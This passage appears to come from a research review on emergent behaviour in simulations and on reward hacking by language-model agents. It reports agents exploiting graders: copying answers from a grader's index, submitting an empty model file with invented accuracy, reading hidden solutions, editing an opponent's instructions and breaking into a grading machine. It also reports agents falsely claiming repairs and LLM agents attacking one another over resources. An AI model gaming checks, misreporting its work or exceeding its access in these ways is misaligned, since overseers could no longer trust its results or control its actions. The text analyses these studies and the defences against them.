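The choice of opponents also mattered. Training against only the latest version of an opponent often let one side get so far ahead that the other couldn't recover. In sumo matches between human-shaped agents, those trained this way won an average of 25 per cent of their games against agents trained with other choices of opponent, while those trained against random versions from the more recent half of their opponents' history won 63 per cent. Agents trained for a long time against one opponent also did badly against unfamiliar opponents, but training against a pool of several reduced this problem. As with the parasites in Avida, older and more varied opponents kept up pressures that a single current opponent did not.

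Hide-and-seek gives a better test of how much the opponents contributed, because Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same physics without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar states. When the reward counted only the positions of boxes, an agent moved boxes a lot, but OpenAI describes the movement as seemingly undirected. When the reward covered everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. Without opponents, the agents did not build forts. But agents that had opponents and no walls developed fewer strategies, and box surfing required the rule that let agents push themselves while off the ground.

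The board game Go, which Bansal and colleagues give as an example, is stronger evidence for their claim because it has no physics engine. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind as saying that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, took 40 days to rediscover corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and then dropped some of them for sequences nobody had known. Even in Go, though, the rules already permitted all of these sequences, and self-play made some of them worth finding.

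Bansal and colleagues don't measure the complexity of either the behaviour or the environment, so their claim can't be tested literally. It is convincing if "environment" means the written rules, since short rules can have vast consequences, but less convincing if it means that new behaviours will keep appearing indefinitely. The hosts in Avida could not progress beyond the hardest of nine functions, and Baker and colleagues concede that hide-and-seek would probably not have produced a seventh stage without new material.

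### A level designer that took sides

Later work made the level itself the product of another learning agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED, in which one program designs levels and two agents play them. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist serves as a standard of comparison. With *U* for an agent's score on a level, the method calculates

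regret = *U*(antagonist) − *U*(protagonist).

The level designer and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. The regret is zero if a level is impossible, because the antagonist and protagonist both score nothing, and also if it is trivial, because they do equally well. The level designer should get the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, which is also a useful level for the protagonist to practise on.

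Dharna and colleagues report that this approach failed on a robot-control task in which the level designer changed the resistance of the robot's joints during each trial. The designer seemed to tell the two agents apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. Regret rose, but the protagonist no longer got problems it could learn from.

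Dharna and colleagues never established how the level designer told the agents apart. They suggest that the agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that identified it. There is no direct evidence for either possibility.

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains that PAIRED's theoretical guarantee assumes that the level designer and the antagonist coordinate, so their collusion is less strange than the word may suggest. In the original algorithm, the designer sets a level before play and both agents face the same one, so it can help the antagonist only by choosing a level that suits the antagonist better. On the robot, the designer could act during a trial, which let it give the two agents different tasks. Fixing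 the forces in advance and using them for both agents should remove that option, although Dharna and colleagues report no test of this.

PAIRED can also run out of problems without collusion. If the antagonist stops improving, the level designer cannot find levels that are solvable but too hard for the protagonist.

### Language models competing for resources

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put language-model agents into small worlds where they must share or fight over resources. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple agents that gather food on a grid. They gave the agents no goal. Each agent could collect energy, send messages, share, reproduce or attack. It lost energy at every step and died if it ran out.

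In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. The researchers also repeated the test with one extra sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack after the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing, without the sentence |
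|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages and their reported spread fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign of genuine survival instincts, because the model attacked less when it thought the danger was only a game. But a model that continues a story in the style its prompt suggests could behave the same way, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

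The prompt also made attacking an obvious choice. It listed "attack and kill" as a way to take energy from nearby agents, and every reply had to include a line for naming a target. With no food on the grid, attacking was the only way for an agent to gain energy by its own action. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", but they don't report a version that left agents to discover the option themselves. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since five of the eight models never attacked under the same instructions.

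Another test did include an assigned task, to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in every trial when the route was safe, but in a third of trials when it crossed poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Refusing goes against the instruction, but the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would soon die. Even the models that always complied advanced fewer than 7 cells on average on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one. If they died on the way, the models that turned back would not have got the treasure by continuing.

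Such agents also fight when resources aren't scarce. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents shared a world where they could leave lasting artifacts for others. Measured aggression (0.093) and territoriality (0.055) were highest when food was plentiful. Agents shared energy in every condition, often more than they acted only for themselves, and they occasionally used deception.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the instructions cause the behaviour. Its agents managed industrial, military and ecological resources and could announce future attacks. The researchers told some agents that they were allowed to lie. Agents without that permission also practised deception, and permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct betrayal. Still, the announcements gave every agent an obvious opportunity to lie, and the researchers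 had misled the agents by telling them that the common resources could regenerate.

A prompt can suggest strategies even when it contains no advice. The agents in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) received no guidance on strategy or cooperation, but they had a list of available actions, and one of their attributes determined how much damage an attack did. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating text uses up the energy that agents need to survive. The competitive and cooperative versions differ only in whether agents are instructed to maximise their own energy or the group's.

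The human writing used to train these models already describes what fighting, sharing and lying can achieve. In these simulations, the models mostly chose among actions the researchers had supplied, and their choices were shaped by that earlier training rather than by selection within the simulation. Those choices can reveal an unwelcome preference, but they are weaker evidence that the environment was rich enough for agents to discover a new strategy, as the seekers did when they climbed onto a box and found that it moved.

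## World size, population and senses

A game of hide-and-seek had at most six agents, and Tierra's memory could hold at most 750 copies of its founding program, so neither experiment can show whether a world with tens of thousands of agents produces strategies that a smaller one does not. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* by running the same simulated ecology on square maps of five sizes, the largest with 256 times the area of the smallest.

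### A world with no reward

Each map is a grid of cells at different heights, and water flows into the low ones. Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses a little water and energy. Bodies consist of biomass, so an agent must gather a surplus before it can have a child. The total amount of biomass never changes. When an agent dies, everything it carried drops into the cell where it stood. Energy slowly grows on uneaten biomass.

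A small neural network without memory controls each agent, which can rest, turn, step forward, eat, reproduce and, in some runs, attack. A child receives a copy of its parent's network with random noise added to the weights, and networks whose agents survive and reproduce become more common. The agents have no reward function and don't learn during their lifetimes.

The starting population grew in proportion to the area, from 128 agents on the 64 × 64 map to 32,768 on the 1024 × 1024 map. Some of the largest runs averaged more than 60,000 agents. *DIRT*, by Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues, compares simulators and puts the population of JaxLife, a similar recent system, in the hundreds. Each run lasted two million steps unless the population died out first.

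### How mining began

The clearest example of a new behaviour comes from Beach, a terrain of sea and land. In one run on a 256 × 256 map, the agents could sense only their own condition and the resources in their own cell. Those that started on land died from lack of water within 5,000 steps, while those in the water multiplied. Some of the survivors wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. After 50,000 steps, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled, and the water held too little to support a large population. The last agent died at about step 185,000.

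In another run, the agents also had a compass showing which of four directions they were facing. Biomass piled up on land as before, but from about step 150,000 some agents walked inland, ate it and used the compass to return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. By step 200,000 the miners had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run.

Mining yielded a lot of food because so many earlier agents had died on land. Their deaths moved the food to a place where only an agent that could get back to water could make lasting use of it. The agents created this stockpile themselves, under rules the researchers had written.

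Mining isn't a misaligned strategy, however, because the miners, like the parasites in Tierra, didn't go against what anyone intended. The same is true of the other behaviours in this ecology. They are evidence about how unplanned behaviour arises, but only indirect evidence about how exploits arise.

### Runs by map size and sensor

Bejjani and colleagues ran each combination of map size and sensors four times on the Beach terrain. They recorded mining in a run if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak.

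| Map | With a compass: runs with mining | With a compass: runs that died out | Without: runs with mining | Without: runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

On the smallest map, one population with a compass mined and later died out, so it appears in both columns. The compass made more difference than the size of the map. On the largest map, three of the four populations without a compass survived for two million steps but didn't meet the criterion for mining.

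That criterion is harder to meet on a large map because 10 per cent of the land is a much bigger area. The first mining event cleared 78 to 85 per cent of the land's biomass on the smallest map but only 11 to 16 per cent on the largest. Some mining on the largest map could therefore have gone uncounted.

Four runs per condition are too few to measure the effect of size precisely, so the researchers analysed another 192 runs, 64 on the 512 × 512 map and 128 on the 128 × 128 map. Half the runs on each map included a compass. The researchers estimated how often each event, such as extinction or the start of mining, happened per unit of time among populations that had not yet experienced it. Populations on the larger map died out at about 4 per cent of the rate on the smaller one and began mining at about six times the rate (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). Populations with a compass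 began mining at about 35 times the rate of those without one.

Bejjani and colleagues write in one sentence of the main text that mining is more frequent and happens sooner on smaller maps. This is almost certainly a slip, because their next sentence and the appendix both report the opposite. They also don't explain how they treated populations that died out before mining. If those runs stayed in the comparison after extinction, when no agent was left to mine, the sixfold difference partly measures survival.

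### Why a larger map helped

More agents produce more mutations, which gives each run more chances to find a useful policy. A larger population may also survive long enough to find one. Some strategies may need distances that a small map can't provide.

Of the proposed requirements, distance has the least support. Half of the populations with a compass mined on the smallest map, so the strategy was possible there. Even without a compass, one population mined on a 256 × 256 map in a separate test that began with 8,192 agents. The mining results support the claim that larger environments make the behaviour more reliable, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large environments.

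The researchers tried to rule out that a large map merely acts like many small ones side by side. They compared 4 runs at 512 × 512, 16 at 256 × 256 and 64 at 128 × 128, so each group had the same total area and number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle-sized ones. It appeared less reliably in the smallest worlds, where many populations died out. They argue that the share of worlds with mining would have been similar across the three groups if size had no effect of its own.

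But mining would appear more often on a large map even if the map's parts never affected one another. A 512 × 512 map has room for sixteen maps of 128 × 128. If each had a one-in-five chance of mining, mining would appear in at least one of them about 97 per cent of the time. One sixteenth of the land is less than the 10 per cent needed to count, so the miners would also have to spread or appear in several places. Even so, the comparison can't rule out that large maps simply offer more chances for mining to appear.

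The populations without a compass provide better evidence that map size affected the outcome. In the main Beach runs, they lasted 55,000 to 90,000 steps on the 128 × 128 map, 110,000 to 185,000 on the 256 × 256 map, and 280,000 to 1,085,000 on the 512 × 512 map. Sixteen separate 128 × 128 maps, with the same total area as the largest map, would probably all have been empty long before the first population on the largest map died out. Part of the reason may be that doubling a map's sides quadruples its water but only doubles its shoreline, so wandering agents should take longer to carry most of the biomass ashore.

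Among populations with a compass, the time at which mining began showed no clear trend with map size. The average for each map was between 40,000 and 85,000 steps. (The four runs on the largest map average about 56,000, although the paper gives 34,000.) The averages for small maps may be too low, because they leave out populations that died before discovering mining. Populations on large maps had much longer to discover it before they ran out of food in the water. The three compass populations that never mined all died out before two million steps.

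Changing the food supply on a map of fixed size had a similar effect. Raising the share of cells that started with biomass from 1/16 to 1/2 increased the average peak population from about 1,600 to 5,350, and mining became more consistent and extinction rarer. Changing only the number of starting agents had no significant effect, because within 50,000 steps the populations converged on the number the resources could support. Sustained population size therefore mattered even when distances stayed the same. Longer survival is the best-supported explanation for the effect of map size, but larger populations also had more chances to discover mining, and the experiments don't fully separate the two.

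Map size also affected which neural networks succeeded. On the 256 × 256 map, every population with the smallest network died out, as did half of those with the largest. On the 512 × 512 map, populations with either network mined consistently. Results from the smaller map alone would have been misleading, as with the small training batches in hide-and-seek. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a large map supports more exploration and keeps a locally successful policy from replacing all the others too quickly.

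### When a sense is useful

A compass helps only if knowing the direction is useful on that terrain. On 512 × 512 maps, all four populations with a compass mined on an island, compared with three of four without one. The numbers were four and one on an isthmus, three and none beside a channel, and two and two around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that an agent on an island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west. Beside a channel or lake, the right direction depends on which side the agent is on, and these agents had no memory of where they had come from.

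In the Ocean terrain, some agents could see a 7 × 7 patch of cells, and all agents could attack. The agents with sight moved less, ate more and reached larger populations. On the largest map, their population averaged about 63,000, compared with 23,000 for agents that had a compass but no sight.

Sight gave a greater advantage on larger maps because agents without it did worse there. Between the 128 × 128 map and the 1024 × 1024 map, population density fell from 67 to 60 agents per thousand cells with sight, and from 52 to 22 without it. Agents without sight tended to gather in the corners of the world, which may explain some of their decline, since a large map has no more corners than a small one.

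Sight also changed how agents attacked. An attack killed every agent in a 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the dead agents had carried. On the largest map, agents with sight spent 1.5 per cent of their actions attacking and killed about 0.73 agents per attack. Agents without sight attacked more than four times as often and killed 0.24 per attack. The researchers see this as evidence of specialised predation but caution that crowding makes kill rates hard to interpret, because an agent in a dense cluster can kill without aiming.

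Predation did not require a large world either. On the 128 × 128 map, agents with sight killed 0.78 agents per attack, slightly more than on the largest map. A wider field of view helped only up to a point. In tests on the 512 × 512 map, a 3 × 3 field of view gave results close to those of agents without sight, and a 9 × 9 field was no better than 7 × 7. The agents had no memory, so they probably had little use for information about cells that far away.

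### Complex ground and complex bodies

Bejjani and colleagues changed the size of the world but kept most of its rules. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) instead changed the ground that simulated creatures had to cross. They evolved bodies with simple controllers on flat, high-friction ground and on 49 courses of slippery blocks. The courses combined seven block heights with seven gap widths, both ranging from 0.025 to 1.6 metres. The creatures couldn't grip the tops of the blocks, so they had to reach into the gaps to push themselves forward.

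The measure of a body's complexity was the entropy of its surface curvature, which is high when the surface has many different angles and low when it is smooth or repetitive. Selecting creatures only for the distance they travelled made bodies more complex over time. Complexity increased more slowly in control runs with the same pattern of reproduction but randomly chosen parents, so selection accounted for some of the increase. But the icy courses did not consistently produce more complex bodies than flat ground.

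Auerbach and Bongard repeated the experiment, selecting for simple bodies as well as distance, with 100 runs on each course and matching sets on flat ground. This time, many of the icy courses produced significantly more complex bodies than flat ground did. On courses with tall blocks and wide gaps, however, the creatures became trapped and evolved simpler bodies than those on flat ground. Complexity couldn't help them travel farther there, so selection mostly favoured simplicity.

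A more complex environment can therefore produce agents that are more complex, equally complex or simpler, depending on how much complexity helps or hinders them. The icy courses were also more complex only in that their height and friction varied, and Auerbach and Bongard didn't rank the courses against one another. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021) uses a more practical measure, how well an evolved body helps an agent learn eight new tasks from scratch, and reports that bodies evolved in complex environments were better for learning.

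### Self-copying programs without a landscape

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the ecology project, asking what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird. Walsman says nobody knows yet whether it would need an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one. There is evidence that self-copying, a much simpler achievement, can arise in a world with no landscape.

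In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round they joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and then separated the halves. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and these could move, change or copy bytes within the pair. There was no map, task or score. Unlike Tierra, the system did not start with a self-copying program.

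Self-copying programs didn't need a spatial layout to emerge. In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs without one, programs that copy themselves over their partners took over within 16,000 rounds. Self-copiers also emerged on a grid of 32,400 programs that could interact only with near neighbours. They spread more slowly there, which gave different versions room to coexist and compete.

The programming language mattered more. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw self-copiers emerge, although they are possible. The shortest one they could write by hand was much longer than self-copiers in the other languages.

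They concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves, since takeovers happened about as often without random mutation. But they could detect a self-copier only after it had spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, used a test that recognises individual self-copiers. With normal interaction, the first one appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Random sampling took 29 million when the strings were completely random, but only 450,000 when on average half their bytes were instructions. Also making it easier for a program to copy itself to exactly the right place reduced this to 94,000.

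Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find the first self-copier in this system, though a self-copier can't take over without it. The world's rules and layout were minimal, but its population was large, with about twice as many programs as there were agents in Bejjani and colleagues' largest runs. The system shows that a striking behaviour can emerge without terrain or senses, at least when there are many attempts.

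The difference between first appearance and takeover also matters for mining, because Bejjani and colleagues detected mining only after it had removed a tenth of the biomass on land. On the small maps, an agent may have gone inland and returned safely many times before the population died out, without leaving enough descendants for mining to reach that threshold.

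## The agent's ability and the difficulty of the honest task

In the ecology of Bejjani and colleagues, a compass made mining much more common, and that compass was part of the agents rather than the map. Exploits also depend on the agent. A flaw in a reward or a grading program has no effect until an agent can find and use it, and an agent that can use it may have little reason to if the honest solution is easy. The same environment can therefore be rich enough for one agent to find a misaligned strategy but not for another.

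### Stronger agents with the same flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept flawed rewards fixed and made the agents stronger. They used four simulations: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these simulations and paired each with a "true" reward not used in training. Four proxies gave the wrong weight to something that mattered, four measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road.

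In one traffic setting, the agent drives some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then never had to brake, so the average speed rose. But the stopped cars made no progress, so the average journey became much longer.

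Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine settings, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the reward fell abruptly. Harris and Suo noticed a similar threshold in their maze when they lengthened the agents' planning horizon. An abrupt fall is worrying because testing weaker agents does not reveal it in advance. But the researchers labelled only 10 to 23 networks per setting for a follow-up test, so the apparently abrupt falls could be steep but gradual.

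That follow-up tried to detect the change by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller network that behaved acceptably. Every detector scored below 60 per cent in at least one setting, and guessing would score 50.

Network size is only one kind of strength, so Pan and colleagues tried three others, each in a single setting:

| What they improved | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
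|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the agent's control over acceleration | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Information about infections, through more testing | COVID | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

The last two results are weaker evidence that greater ability leads to exploits, because the stronger agents scored no higher on the proxy and only settled on policies that the designer liked less.

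Two of the five failures also depend on whose wishes count as the true reward, which makes them less convincing than the three traffic failures. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. A doctor might well prefer the larger network. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but lost true reward because early restrictions are politically damaging.

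In one Riverraid setting, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, and the true reward was the game score. Greater ability helped here, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they survived without flying anywhere.

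### Longer honest work

The cars earned more reward by stopping than by merging, so a stronger agent had more reason to stop. Many other exploits earn no more than honest work does. For example, a program that copies the answers to a test gets the same mark as one that works them out, and copying saves little effort if the program can work them out easily. For exploits of this kind, the difficulty of the honest task should matter, and a more capable agent could have less reason to cheat.

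*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty on 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025. Each worked as an agent with a command line, a Python interpreter and access to files, and had 15 minutes per task. The four families of tasks were building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from damaged pieces. Thaman left grading scripts and supporting data where the agents could read them, as many public benchmarks do.

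In one task, an agent running OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for the identifiers of certain requests, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It listed the files in its folder, found an index that the grader used, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

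Thaman's software identified exploits from logs of everything the agents ran, read and wrote. In a manual check, 3 of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and 50 unflagged runs contained no exploits. The software scored correctness separately, so a run could be correct and still count as an exploit.

Every task also had a hard variant. This raised the median number of tool calls in successful honest runs from 12 to 23.

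| Model | Standard tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
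| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. If difficulty made no difference and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise once in 8,192 times. Models that already had high exploit rates had the largest increases in percentage points, but the rates of models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o grew by a larger factor.

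The differences between individual models are less certain. Each model attempted 10 instances of each task family and 35 longer chains of tasks, or about 275 scored observations if each of the six steps in an instance counts separately. With no exploits in 275 observations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent. The rise from 0 to 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 isn't significant by itself, and the order of the models below 1 per cent means very little. Some of the rates for single task families are also hard to reconcile with the sample size. One exploit in a family's roughly 70 observations would be 1.4 per cent, yet Thaman reports rates as low as 0.3 per cent.

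Thaman attributes the increase in exploit rates to longer honest work, because the hard variants left the available exploits unchanged. But these variants also had tighter time and memory limits and more decoy files. Thaman's rules for restricting file access list decoys among the material an agent might misuse, so the extra decoys may have added opportunities for exploits. The experiment shows that these changes together raised exploit rates, but not how much of the rise came from the longer work.

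Ability doesn't explain the differences between models either. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the standard tasks, but their exploit rates were 0 and 11.8 per cent, respectively. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but their rates were 0.6 and 13.9 per cent. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning from the start. Thaman considers this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploits, but not a clean test, because other parts of the training also differed. Equally skilled agents can therefore start exploiting the same flaw at very different levels of difficulty.

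### Work the agent cannot check

In the chains, an agent had to complete up to seven tasks in order, using the output of each in the next. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. If an agent had the same small chance of cheating on every task, going from four tasks to five would raise the rate by only about a quarter.

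Thaman's explanation is that an agent can check its own work in the first four steps, for example by counting records or validating a file format. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges on data the agent cannot see. An agent that cannot tell whether its honest work will pass has more reason to look for another way to pass.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each model attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains of length five. The average exploit rate on those chains was 8.1 per cent, or about five chains. The program-speeding tasks also had hidden tests at their third and fourth steps, although Thaman describes the jump at step five as consistent across all four families. A better test would give agents the same fifth step with and without the grader's data.

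The evidence for removing opportunities is much stronger. Thaman made four changes to the environment: restricting which files the agent could read, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and protecting the grader with strict checks on what it accepted. Together they cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved hardly moved, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. (The 6.5 per cent is higher than the average of the standard rates in the table, about 4.6 per cent, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some way.)

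Protecting the grader was the most effective single change, but it still left an exploit rate of 3.8 per cent. If the four changes had worked independently, together they would have left a rate of about 1.3 per cent, and the actual combined rate was slightly lower. In the log task, o3 did the honest work once the index was gone, so although greater difficulty had made exploits more attractive, the agent still needed one to be available.

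### Harder puzzles with the same shortcuts

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) could vary difficulty more cleanly in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* because they planted the exploits themselves. They gave language-model agents text puzzles and a small simulated file system. One hidden file held the solution, and another held the puzzle's source code, which had a bug the agent could use. The software recorded an exploit whenever an agent read the solution or used the bug.

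Researchers made three puzzles harder in five steps. They allowed fewer guesses in the word-guessing game Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled the tiles more in a sliding-tile puzzle. Five models played each version 10 times. Exploit rates rose with difficulty for most models and puzzles, although 10 runs per version are too few to show accurately how the rates change with difficulty.

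Removing guesses in Wordle makes honest play more likely to fail without making it longer. Together with Thaman's results, the Wordle result suggests that an agent may turn to an exploit either because the honest solution takes too long or because it probably won't succeed.

Experience with the environment also mattered. In a separate test, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Two of the five models never used the hidden file containing the solution. The other three often played several games before first using it, and after that they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive, but a simpler explanation is that the agents remembered where the file was. A test of only one game would have missed many of these exploits, even though the file was there from the start.

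Roth and colleagues also ran 12 models on 21 games. The average exploit rate ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the type of exploit mattered a great deal:

| Model | Read the hidden solution | Used the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Edited the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
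| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

These rates come from small samples. Each model made five attempts at each game, and only five games had a bug, so GPT-5.4's 28 per cent is probably 7 attempts out of 25. Even so, differences as large as those for Gemini and Grok are unlikely to be chance. A designer who tested only for stolen solutions would have found nothing wrong with GPT-5.4.

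Weaker models didn't necessarily cheat more. In games with a hidden solution, GPT-5.4 mini never read the solution, even though it won only 34 per cent of the games it played honestly. Grok 4.1 Fast won 66 per cent of its honest games but had the highest exploit rate. Making the task harder raises a given model's exploit rate, but the task's difficulty relative to each model's ability doesn't predict which model will have the higher rate.

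### Repairing live systems

The hardest honest tasks in these studies are in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had up to an hour to repair faults in running business and messaging software. Across 20 tasks, 38 per cent of 3,000 attempts succeeded, compared with about 83 per cent in Thaman's benchmark. If difficulty alone produced exploits, exploits should have been common in *Incident-Arena*.

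It isn't clear whether it was. Fu and colleagues had four language models read the records afterwards and classify each attempt, and all four judged 2,272 of them:

| Judge | Suspicious | Clear exploit strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1% | 3.2% |

The two Claude judges gave the same label to 89 per cent of attempts, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra agreed on only 44 per cent. The judges agreed more on which attempts were more suspicious, so much of their disagreement was over how suspicious an attempt had to be to count as an exploit. These figures can't support a precise exploit rate, let alone a comparison between easy and hard tasks.

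All four judges found clear exploit strategies rare. The benchmark's design may explain this. Hidden checks measured whether the software recovered under continuing traffic, and whether the repair survived a restart or another trigger of the fault. The team had also set other agents to look for loopholes in each task and closed the ones those agents found. As in Thaman's hardened tasks, an agent could be struggling and still have few exploits available. But Fu and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with a weaker grader, so this explanation remains an inference.

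The result was different in an earlier version of the benchmark, which left out some of the instructions an agent needed to submit its work. An agent running Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine instead of completing the task. Fu and colleagues blame how they built the environment, and report seeing more exploits in badly constructed tasks. Without the missing instructions, probably no agent could have completed the task honestly, however able it was.

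An impossible task doesn't always lead to deliberate cheating, though. In another test, a separate process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Of 17 agents, 11 reported that they had fixed the fault, each after running a test that happened to succeed before the fault came back. Judging from the records, they seem to have been overconfident rather than trying to deceive the grader. Counting every false report as an exploit would have overstated the exploit rate.

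### What the agent already knows

An agent that starts with no knowledge has to reach an exploit by trial and error, usually through intermediate steps that the search rewards. A language-model agent can skip much of this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned that an empty file would pass by reading the checking script and working out what it didn't check. Of the exploits Thaman recorded from models with visible reasoning, 72 per cent came with an explicit justification. One agent used its knowledge of how programmers organise files to reason that a folder of supporting data probably contained a precomputed index, and that looking there first would be quicker than scanning the logs, so it needed only a few steps to reach the exploit.

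Knowledge can also reach an agent through its reward. A language model's judgements of progress shaped the extra reward given to the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle, though the agent was not itself a language model. Nothing suggests that the language model contained information about the loophole. If Klissarov and colleagues are right that the agent found it by exploring more thoroughly, general judgements of progress were enough to make an obscure exploit reachable.

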